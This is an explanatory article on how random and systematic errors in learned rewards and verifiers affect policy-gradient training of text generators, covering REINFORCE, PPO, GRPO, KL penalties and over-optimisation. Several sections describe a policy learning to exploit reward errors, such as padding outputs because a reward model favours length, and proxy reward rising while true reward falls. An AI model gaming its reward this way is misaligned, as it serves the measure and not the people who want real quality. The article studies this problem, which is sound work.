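# How noisy and flawed learned rewards affect policy-gradient training of text generators

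## How a text generator is trained on a learned reward

A text generator is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. Examples include machine translation systems and the large language models behind chatbots. Developers usually train a text generator in two stages. The generator first learns by imitation, predicting each next word in a large body of human text. It then writes its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring outputs more likely.

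The reward is a number that scores each output. The designer of a translation system wants translations that are accurate and read well, and this quality is the true reward. Nobody can measure it for every output during training, so the designer uses a proxy reward, which may be an automatic metric, a person's rating, a trained model's prediction or a check of the final answer. The gap between the true reward and the proxy reward is the reward error. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

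### The policy and its gradient

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. For a text generator it is simplest to treat a whole output as one action. Given an input $x$, a generator with parameters $\theta$ assigns each possible output $y$ a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words:

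$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training tries to raise the expected reward, $V(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$. No computer can work through this sum directly. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ different outputs of ten words. The way round the problem is the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the gradient of the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

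$$\nabla_\theta V=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of the average reward from samples. The algorithm draws an output, looks up its reward, computes the direction in parameter space that would make the output more probable, and steps in that direction in proportion to the reward. The later policy-gradient methods are variations on REINFORCE.

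The gradient is taken only of $\log\pi_\theta$, which is easy to differentiate because the developer's own network computes it. The reward only multiplies this gradient, so it need not be smooth or come with an explanation. It can be a count of matching words, a star rating, or a pass from a test program. However, the update contains no information about why an output scored as it did. In the basic method, the same reward multiplies the gradient for every word of an output, so an error in the reward directly changes the size of the update.

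REINFORCE estimates are also very noisy, because a few samples stand in for an astronomically large set. The usual remedy is a baseline $b(x)$, a reference reward that the algorithm subtracts from each reward. What remains, $r(x,y)-b(x)$, is the advantage. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without a baseline, the algorithm pushes up every output that it happens to sample, including the poor ones. With the average reward as baseline, it pushes up the better-than-average outputs and pushes down the rest. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient as it was, because

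$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

### Keeping the policy from moving too far

Sampling text is expensive, so developers like to take several gradient steps on one batch of outputs. After the first step the policy has changed and the batch is slightly out of date. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that repeated steps of this kind often produce destructively large updates. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ between a word's present probability and its probability when the batch was sampled, and maximises

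$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Take a word that had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12, and the word gets no further push from this batch. If the advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. When the policy has moved the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the full correction goes through. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

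Clipping limits each update. It does not limit the total distance over a long run, since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ moves along with the policy. For that developers use a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, here how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the generator as it stood before this stage of training. In its common form the penalty is part of the reward:

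$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The average of the logarithm over the policy's outputs is the KL divergence. With $\beta=0.04$, an output that training has made about 150 times as probable as it was at the start has 0.2 subtracted from its reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model from the company DeepSeek, describes the penalty as the standard guard against over-optimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. However, the penalty depends only on how much more probable an output has become, not on whether the increase came from better quality or a reward error. Lambert notes that many developers who train on checkable answers now switch the penalty off.

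### Advantages within a group

PPO normally gets its baseline from a second neural network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. The advantage of output $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-m}{s},\qquad m=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G r_j,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G(r_j-m)^2}$$

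where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

*DeepSeekMath* keeps PPO's clipped objective but moves the KL penalty from the reward into a separate term in the loss. It used groups of 64 outputs per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

Suppose the policy generates a group of four answers to a mathematics problem, only answer A is right, and a checking program gives a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. If the program also wrongly accepts answer B, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

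| Answer | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with B wrongly accepted | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D (wrong) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Scoring one answer wrongly changes all four updates. B's advantage is now positive, so training makes B more likely, and the right answer's advantage shrinks by more than 40 per cent. An error that is the same for the whole group has no effect, because adding 0.3 to all four rewards changes none of the advantages. If all four rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

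The exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by three instead of four inside the variance would give +1.5 and −0.5 in the correct case. Some researchers object to dividing by the standard deviation at all, because it enlarges the advantages for problems that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this step out, which would give +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert sees a drawback in that too, because it gives less weight to a hard problem with a single correct answer in the group, which may be the most useful problem in the batch.

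### From BLEU to verifiers

Machine translation was an early testing ground for these methods, and its reward was BLEU, an automatic metric from 2002. BLEU compares a translation with a human reference translation. For each length $n$ from one to four words, it takes the share $p_n$ of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Gu, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation*, write the score as a geometric average of these shares times a brevity penalty BP, which lowers the score of outputs that are too short. With equal weights this is

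$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

For the reference "the meeting was put off until Monday", BLEU gives the output "the meeting was put off until Friday" a score of 0.81, although the day is wrong. The output "they postponed the meeting to Monday" is correct but scores 0, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference and BLEU multiplies the match rates for different sequence lengths. Gu and colleagues, among others, therefore train on smoothed versions of BLEU, which raise the zero score but still score the wrong translation higher than the correct one.

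Translation researchers turned to policy gradients around 2016 because imitation had two weaknesses, which Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. First, imitation trains the generator to predict single words, while researchers judged finished systems by BLEU on whole sentences, and BLEU is not differentiable. Second, imitation trains the generator to continue only human-written text. In use it has to continue its own text, so an early mistake leaves it with a kind of input it was not trained on, which leads to more mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues called this exposure bias. REINFORCE addresses both weaknesses because it accepts any score and trains on the generator's own outputs.

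Ranzato and colleagues never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time, so they first trained the generator by imitation, then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. On German–English translation this raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a second network, the critic, to predict how much BLEU each possible next word would eventually add, and gave it the reference translation as input. In their main comparison on the same data, the score rose from 19.33 to 21.66, and to 22.24 when the critic served only as a baseline for REINFORCE. The gain was smaller when the generator searched among several candidate sentences instead of always taking the likeliest next word, with imitation alone reaching 21.46 and the best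 method 22.58.

Stronger generators had less room to improve. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) applied REINFORCE to the newer Transformer networks. Their best setting raised BLEU from 24.29 to 24.72 on Chinese–English translation and from 27.02 to 27.23 on English–German.

All these gains are in the proxy reward, and an early experiment on news headlines by Ranzato and colleagues suggests that such gains can be narrow. They trained one generator on BLEU and another on ROUGE, which counts how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output. The generator trained on ROUGE reached a BLEU of only 5.80, compared with 8.16 for plain imitation and 9.32 for the generator trained on BLEU.

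Human ratings remove the need for a reference translation. A person who knows both languages reads the output and rates it, say, from one to five stars, and REINFORCE can use the rating directly as the reward. But people are slow, and training requires scores for a great many outputs. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a network called a reward model to predict them, and use it to score all other outputs.

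Most reward models learn from comparisons, since people often find it easier to pick the better of two outputs than to put a number on one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this with pairs of short video clips of simulated behaviour, and developers later carried the method over to text. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ as

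$$P(y_a\succ y_b\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)]\big)}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons it has not seen. The policy gradient does not need absolute scores either, because a baseline removes any constant shared by all outputs for the same input.

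The newest source of reward is the verifier, a program or model that marks an output correct or incorrect. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages. Verifiers suit mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, but they still make mistakes. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and a program that checks only the last line accepts a correct answer even if the argument before it is faulty.

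### Random and systematic error

How much damage a reward error does depends on what the error correlates with. An error is random if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the input or the output. For example, a reviewer who rates translations with stars might sometimes click the star next to the intended one, equally often for long and short sentences and for legal texts and recipes. These errors may still depend on the translation's quality, because a slip on a five-star translation can only lower the rating. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* assumes this kind of error when it gives its raters a constant chance of a wrong choice, however large the difference between the clips they compare.

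A systematic error is tied to a property of the input or the output. For example, BLEU gives a low score to the correct translation "they postponed the meeting to Monday" because its wording differs from the reference, and it penalizes other correct translations in the same way. Averaging repeated ratings from one or more reviewers reduces the effect of misclicks, but recomputing BLEU gives the same score. A reward model also returns the same score for the same output every time, so its errors are never random in the strict sense, though they may be so irregular that a policy learns no pattern from them.

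Some systematic errors are exploitable, meaning that they raise an output's score and the policy can learn to trigger them. For example, a reward model may learn from its comparisons that longer translations tend to win. If a few of the policy's sampled translations contain a needless extra clause, they score above the baseline, so the update makes them more probable and the next batch contains more of them.

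## What theory says about random errors in the reward

The simplest random error is noise that averages to zero, as when a reviewer's ratings scatter around a translation's true reward but are not too high or too low on average. This noise does not change the direction of the average REINFORCE update, but it increases the number of samples that training needs.

### Zero-mean noise

Write the observed reward as $\hat r=r+e$, where $r$ is the true reward and the noise $e$ has mean zero for every output. The REINFORCE estimate from one sampled output then has two parts:

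$$\hat g=(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+e\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

For a fixed output, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ does not depend on the noise, so averaging the second part over the noise gives $\mathbb{E}[e\mid x,y]\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=0$. Averaging the first part over outputs gives the true gradient, so the noisy estimate is correct on average, or unbiased.

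The noise does add variance. If it has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every output, then

$$\text{Var}[\hat g]=\text{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}}+\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\rVert^2\big]$$

where the variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its components. Averaging over $n$ independent outputs divides both terms by $n$.

For example, suppose a policy produces one of two translations of a sentence, with true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and samples each half the time. Its only parameter is the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds of the better translation. If $P$ is the probability of the better translation, the expected reward is $0.4+0.2P$, and its gradient with respect to the logit difference is $0.2\,P(1-P)=0.05$. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the better translation and −0.5 for the worse one. With a baseline of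 0.5 and no noise, a single sample gives the exact gradient, since the estimate is $0.1\times0.5=0.05$ from the better translation and $(-0.1)\times(-0.5)=0.05$ from the worse one.

If the reward also contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the update multiplies this noise by 0.5 or −0.5, so a single-sample estimate has a standard deviation of 0.15, three times the signal. If the noise is normally distributed, 37 per cent of single-sample estimates have the wrong sign. The standard error of an average over $n$ samples is $0.15/\sqrt n$, so 36 samples reduce it to 0.025, half the signal. The average then has the wrong sign about 2 per cent of the time.

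Without the baseline, the two translations contribute +0.3 and −0.2. Their average is still 0.05, but the standard deviation is 0.25 even with perfect rewards. Noise raises the variance from 0.0625 to 0.085, so it takes about 136 samples to reach the precision that 100 would give without noise. In this example, omitting the baseline adds more variance than the noisy ratings do.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a version of the result for rewards that arrive step by step. Their main subject is policies that train inside a learned simulation of their environment, but the theorem covers any policy that REINFORCE trains over a fixed number of steps $H$. Each step's reward carries independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and a discount factor $\gamma<1$ reduces the weight of later rewards. With $K$ independent runs, the estimate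 is unbiased and

$$\text{Var}[\hat g]\le\text{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}}+\frac{\sigma^2HW^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$W^2$ is the largest squared gradient norm $\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2$ at any step of a run, averaged over runs. The bound contains $H$ because noise enters at every step, and $(1-\gamma)^2$ because noise in one step's reward also multiplies the gradients of all earlier actions. For a single reward on a whole output ($H=1$, $\gamma=0$), the bound equals the exact noise term derived above. For long runs it may be far too high, because it allows for the worst case, in which the gradients of all steps point the same way.

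### Many cheap ratings or fewer careful ones

A developer with a fixed budget for ratings can buy many quick ratings or fewer careful ones. If the ratings for one run cost $c$, a budget of $B$ covers $K=B/c$ runs. Timor and colleagues substitute this into their bound and find that the noise term is proportional to $c\,\sigma^2(c)$, where $\sigma^2(c)$ is the noise variance at that price. The best price therefore depends on how fast the noise falls as the price rises.

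| Noise variance at price $c$ | What happens to $c\,\sigma^2(c)$ | Choice that minimises the noise term |
|---|---|---|
| $A/c^{a}$ with $a>1$ | Falls as the price rises | The most careful ratings |
| $A/c^{a}$ with $a=1$ | Stays constant | No difference |
| $A/c^{a}$ with $a<1$ | Rises with the price | The cheapest ratings |
| Falls in a straight line to zero at a price $c_{\max}$ | Zero at both ends, highest in the middle | Either extreme |
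| A fixed minimum plus $A/c$ | Rises with the price | The cheapest ratings |

Averaging several people's independent ratings of the same output is the case $a=1$, because four ratings cost four times as much as one, and their average has a quarter of the variance. In the translation example with a baseline, 36 ratings give a standard error of 0.025 whether they cover 36 translations once each or nine translations four times each.

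However, the comparison in the table leaves out ordinary sampling variance, which is larger when fewer translations are sampled. Without the baseline, 136 translations with one rating each give a standard error of 0.025, while 34 translations with four ratings each give 0.045. Sampling variance therefore favours more translations with one rating each. The cost of generating the translations, which is not part of the rating budget, favours fewer translations with more ratings each.

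The calculation also assumes that cheap ratings are noisier but not biased. If hurried raters tend to favour longer translations, for example, their errors no longer have mean zero for every output, and Timor and colleagues show that averaging over more runs cannot remove such an error.

### Yes/no rewards

A verifier's errors cannot have mean zero for every output, because a mistake on a correct answer always lowers the reward from 1 to 0, and a mistake on a wrong answer always raises it from 0 to 1. These errors bias the estimate in a simple way.

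Let FP be the false-positive rate, the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and FN the false-negative rate, the probability that it rejects a correct one. The average observed reward is $1-\text{FN}$ for a correct answer and FP for a wrong one. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid r]=\text{FP}+(1-\text{FP}-\text{FN})\,r$$

Setting $r=0$ gives FP and setting $r=1$ gives $1-\text{FN}$. Like a baseline, the constant FP drops out of the expected gradient. What remains is the true gradient times

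$$J=1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, $J$ is 0.7, so the average REINFORCE update points in the same direction as it would with an error-free reward but is only 70 per cent as long. A developer who knew both rates could restore the length by using $(\hat r-\text{FP})/J$ as the reward, but this would increase the variance.

A verifier can have high accuracy but a $J$ of 0, in which case training on it teaches the policy nothing about correctness. For example, if 90 per cent of a policy's answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate, but its FP is 1 and its FN is 0, so its $J$ is 0.

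The lower $J$ is, the more answers are needed to estimate the signal. Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly half the time, the two error rates are equal, and the baseline is 0.5. By the same calculation as in the translation example, it takes $4(1-J^2)/J^2$ answers to bring the standard error down to half the signal, which is 12 answers at $J=0.5$, 96 at $J=0.2$ and 396 at $J=0.1$.

The formula is a straight line because a yes/no reward has only two values, and a straight line fits any two points. Star ratings have more than two values, and errors can only lower the top rating and raise the bottom one. The average observed rating may therefore be a curved function of the true rating. If it is, the errors change how much an improvement at one point on the scale raises the reward compared with an equal improvement at another.

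### The mean-field prediction for GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rate or Fate?* whether verifier errors only slow down GRPO or also change where training ends. Their mean-field analysis replaces random samples with their averages and treats many small updates as one continuous movement. For a single prompt, let $w$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer.

A share $q(w)=(1-\text{FN})-Jw$ of all answers gets a reward of 1, so the rewards have a standard deviation of $s(w)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. On average a correct answer's reward is higher than a wrong answer's by $J$, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation the gap in advantage is $J/s(w)$. The update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to $w(1-w)$ times this gap, and converting from log-odds to probability brings in $w(1-w)$ a second time. With learning rate $\eta$, the result is

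$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s(w)}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive between the extremes, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

- If $J>0$, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero.
- If $J=0$, there is no systematic change.
- If $J<0$, wrong answers take over and training makes the policy worse.

A policy that never gives a correct answer to a prompt does not change, because it has no correct answer to reinforce. If there are several kinds of correct and wrong answers, an extra positive factor changes the speed of learning but not its direction.

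Rad and colleagues sum up the case $J>0$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that a noisy verifier and a perfect one lead to the same result at different speeds. They estimate that training with $J=0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. (Their paper gives the ratio of speeds as $1/J$, but in the equation above the speed rises with $J$.) The doubling is exact when half the answers are wrong and the two error rates are equal. In other cases the delay can be longer.

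If a policy starts with half its answers wrong, training with a perfect verifier eventually reduces that share to 1 per cent. After the same number of steps, the equation gives about 4 per cent wrong answers for a verifier with FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2. This verifier takes more than three times as many steps to reach 1 per cent, although $J$ is 0.7. With a perfect verifier, GRPO speeds up the last stage of training because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages once nearly all answers are correct. False negatives limit this boost by keeping the rewards varied. In the long run, the share of wrong answers shrinks as $1/t$ with false negatives and as $1/t^2$ without them.

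False positives also slow learning, and in this model they do more harm than false negatives when the policy is weak but less when it is strong. Suppose $J$ is 0.3 and 90 per cent of the answers are wrong. The gap in advantage $J/s(w)$ is then 1.76 if all the errors are false negatives, but only 0.68 if they are all false positives. When 90 per cent of the answers are correct, the two figures are swapped. Several groups have since tested the role of $J$ by deliberately corrupting verifiers.

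### Flipping a whole group

There is one kind of error for which the effect on GRPO's advantages has an exact and simple form. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, consider a verifier that, with probability $p$, reverses its verdicts on all the answers in a group at once. A reward $r_i$ becomes $1-r_i$, the group mean becomes one minus the old mean, and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage therefore changes sign:

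$$A_i'=\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\text{mean}(r))}{\text{std}(r)}=-A_i$$

The group keeps its correct advantages with probability $1-p$ and gets the reversed ones with probability $p$, so the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i']=(1-p)A_i-pA_i=(1-2p)A_i$$

In the earlier group of four answers, the advantages were +1.73 for the correct answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. With $p=0.2$, they average +1.04 and −0.35. These averages keep the right sign for any $p$ below 0.5. Since both error rates equal $p$, the factor $1-2p$ equals $J$.

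Plesner and colleagues also analyze a verifier that makes two separate random decisions for the group: whether to reject all correct answers (with probability FN) and whether to accept all wrong answers (with probability FP). If both errors happen, the advantages change sign. If only one happens, all rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. The average advantage is again $J$ times the correct one, but when FP and FN are equal, the advantage has half the variance it has under the single flip. Two verifiers with the same error rates can therefore produce differently distributed updates.

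The identity requires every reward in the group to flip. In the code-generation setup of Plesner and colleagues, an answer without a code block always received −0.25, even when the other rewards flipped. The policy could therefore still learn to produce a code block at $p=0.5$, where the verdicts on correctness carry no information.

### Where the argument breaks down

The proof of unbiasedness requires the update to be linear in the reward, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes it nonlinear. In a group with one copy of each of the two translations, the better one might always get its true reward of 0.6, while the worse one gets 0.7 with probability 4/7 and 0 otherwise, which averages to its true reward of 0.4. This noise has mean zero, so REINFORCE's gradient is still correct on average. But in a group of two with unequal rewards, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, however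 small the difference. The better translation therefore gets +1 with probability 3/7 and −1 with probability 4/7, so on average GRPO makes the worse translation more likely.

This reversal cannot happen with yes/no rewards if the errors are independent and $J$ is positive. Only the size of the signal changes. For example, if the verifier flips each of the four verdicts separately with probability 0.2, the correct answer's average advantage is 0.99, compared with 1.04 when it flips all four together. Dr. GRPO, the variant without the division, avoids the problem for both kinds of reward. When the outputs in a group are equally good, the division also scales even tiny noise up to advantages of normal size, so the policy makes a full update on noise alone.

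Clipping is also asymmetric. Once a word's probability has risen past the upper limit, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but an advantage that a flip has made negative still pushes it down at full strength. Correct and flipped signals therefore no longer cancel at $p=0.5$, and the noise pulls the word back towards the permitted range. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no effect on their equation to a first approximation if the steps are small compared with the clipping range.

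"Rate, not fate" describes unlimited training, but real budgets are finite. In the translation example, the number of samples needed to average out the rating noise is $9/(P(1-P))$. It rises from 36 at $P=0.5$ to 100 at $P=0.9$ and about 900 at $P=0.99$, because the true gradient shrinks faster than the noise. Sampling can have a similar effect even when rewards are exact. In *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, Han and Yang (2026) calculated the ratio of noise to signal for simple control systems with exact rewards and found that it typically rises as the policy approaches the optimum. Their systems are far from text generation, but the translation example shows the same pattern. Small groups also add chance fluctuations, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift in a small population. If $J$ is near zero, a policy may by chance stop giving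 correct answers to a prompt, which leaves it no correct answers to learn from.

With a KL penalty, noise affects the policy that training converges to as well as the speed of training. A verifier with a lower $J$ provides a weaker reward signal, so the penalty keeps the final policy closer to the reference. For a policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the log-odds of a correct answer equal their reference value plus $J/\beta$. If the reference policy is right half the time and $\beta=0.5$, a perfect verifier leads to 88 per cent correct answers and one with $J=0.5$ to 73 per cent. At $\beta=0.04$, both lead to more than 99.99 per cent. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern for GRPO, where the final policy is better than the reference for positive $J$, equal to it at $J=0$, and worse for negative $J$.

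The most serious problem is noise that depends on the input. The $J$ in the mean-field equation applies to a single prompt, and its average can be high even when it is negative on some prompts. Suppose a verifier has $J=0.9$ on 90 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, but the answer key is wrong for the other 10 per cent. On those problems the verifier rejects every correct answer, and if a fifth of the policy's wrong answers match the key, $J$ is −0.2. The average over all problems is still 0.79, but every time a problem with a wrong key comes up, the updates favour the wrong answer in the key. Plesner and colleagues, by contrast, drew new random flips each time a prompt was used, so the errors could average out. They point out that language models acting as verifiers make errors that are neither uniform nor independent, because their verdicts depend on factors such as the wording of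 the prompt.

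## What theory says about systematic errors in the reward

Averaging over more samples reduces noise but not a systematic error, which is the same every time an output comes up. If $e(x,y)$ is the average error for output $y$, the expected REINFORCE update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[e(x,y)]$$

The second term is the gradient of the average error. Training favours outputs with large positive errors in the same way that it favours good outputs. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the two terms.

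In the earlier translation example, the true rewards were 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratings had noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose raters add 0.3 to the worse translation's rating because it is longer. The average ratings are then 0.6 and 0.7, and the gradient is −0.025 instead of +0.05. With a baseline of 0.65, the gradient estimate from a single sample points in the wrong direction 57 per cent of the time. This rises to 84 per cent when the estimate is averaged over 36 samples and 98 per cent over 144.

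### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits how far training can follow the errors. For a fixed input, write $\hat r(y)$ for the proxy reward and $\pi_0$ for the reference policy. Training maximises

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\hat r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

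where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero if $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. An extra point of proxy reward multiplies an output's probability, relative to the other outputs, by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 55 at $\beta=0.25$.

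In this example, a policy has three possible outputs. An ordinary one has a starting probability of 0.69 and a reward of 0.5, and a good one has a starting probability of 0.30 and a reward of 1. A flawed one has a starting probability of 0.01 and a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the reward model scored the flawed output correctly.

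| $\beta$ | P(ordinary) | P(good) | P(flawed) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Mean true reward without the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at about 0.69 near $\beta=0.67$ and then falls. This is over-optimisation, and researchers have measured similar curves with trained reward models. At first, the policy gains more true reward by shifting probability from the ordinary output to the good one than it loses by shifting probability to the flawed one. Once $\beta$ is below 0.29, the flawed output is more likely than the good one.

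The exponential comes from the choice of KL divergence. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the optimum that covers several other penalties. One of them adds to the KL penalty a chi-squared term, which grows with the square of the change in an output's relative probability. If $u=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, the KL optimum satisfies $\log u=\hat r/\beta+\text{constant}$, while the combined penalty gives $\log u+2u=\hat r/\beta+\text{constant}$. For high rewards, $u$ then grows roughly linearly instead of exponentially. In the three-output example, the combined penalty reaches a mean true reward of 0.79 at $\beta=0.1$, more than the KL penalty achieves at any $\beta$. However, the flawed output still comes to dominate as $\beta$ approaches zero.

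### Errors with heavy tails

The flawed output's error of 2 is modest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty can do when the reference policy occasionally produces outputs with enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, that is, on how fast the probability of a value above $z$ shrinks as $z$ grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

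$$\lim_{z\to\infty}e^{sz}\,P(X>z)=\infty\quad\text{for every }s>0$$

The normal and exponential distributions have light tails. A distribution with $P(X>z)=1/z^3$ has a heavy one.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, $Z$ is infinite and the formula for the optimum breaks down. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then have a mean proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the reference policy as close to zero as one likes. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all outputs that score above $t$ to $c/t$. Since each of these outputs scores more than $t$, together they add roughly $c$ or more to the mean reward. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

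$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,P(U>t)}$$

When $c=1$ and the tail is $1/z^3$, the KL divergence is about 0.08 for a threshold of 100 and 0.002 for a threshold of 10,000, so it approaches zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail, it is 0.94 and 1.00 at the same thresholds, because outputs with very high scores are so rare that making them common enough requires a large divergence.

At the threshold of 10,000, the policy differs noticeably from the reference policy in only one output in 10,000. If the true reward $V$ has a light tail, such a small KL divergence can raise its mean only slightly. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward stays where it started, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

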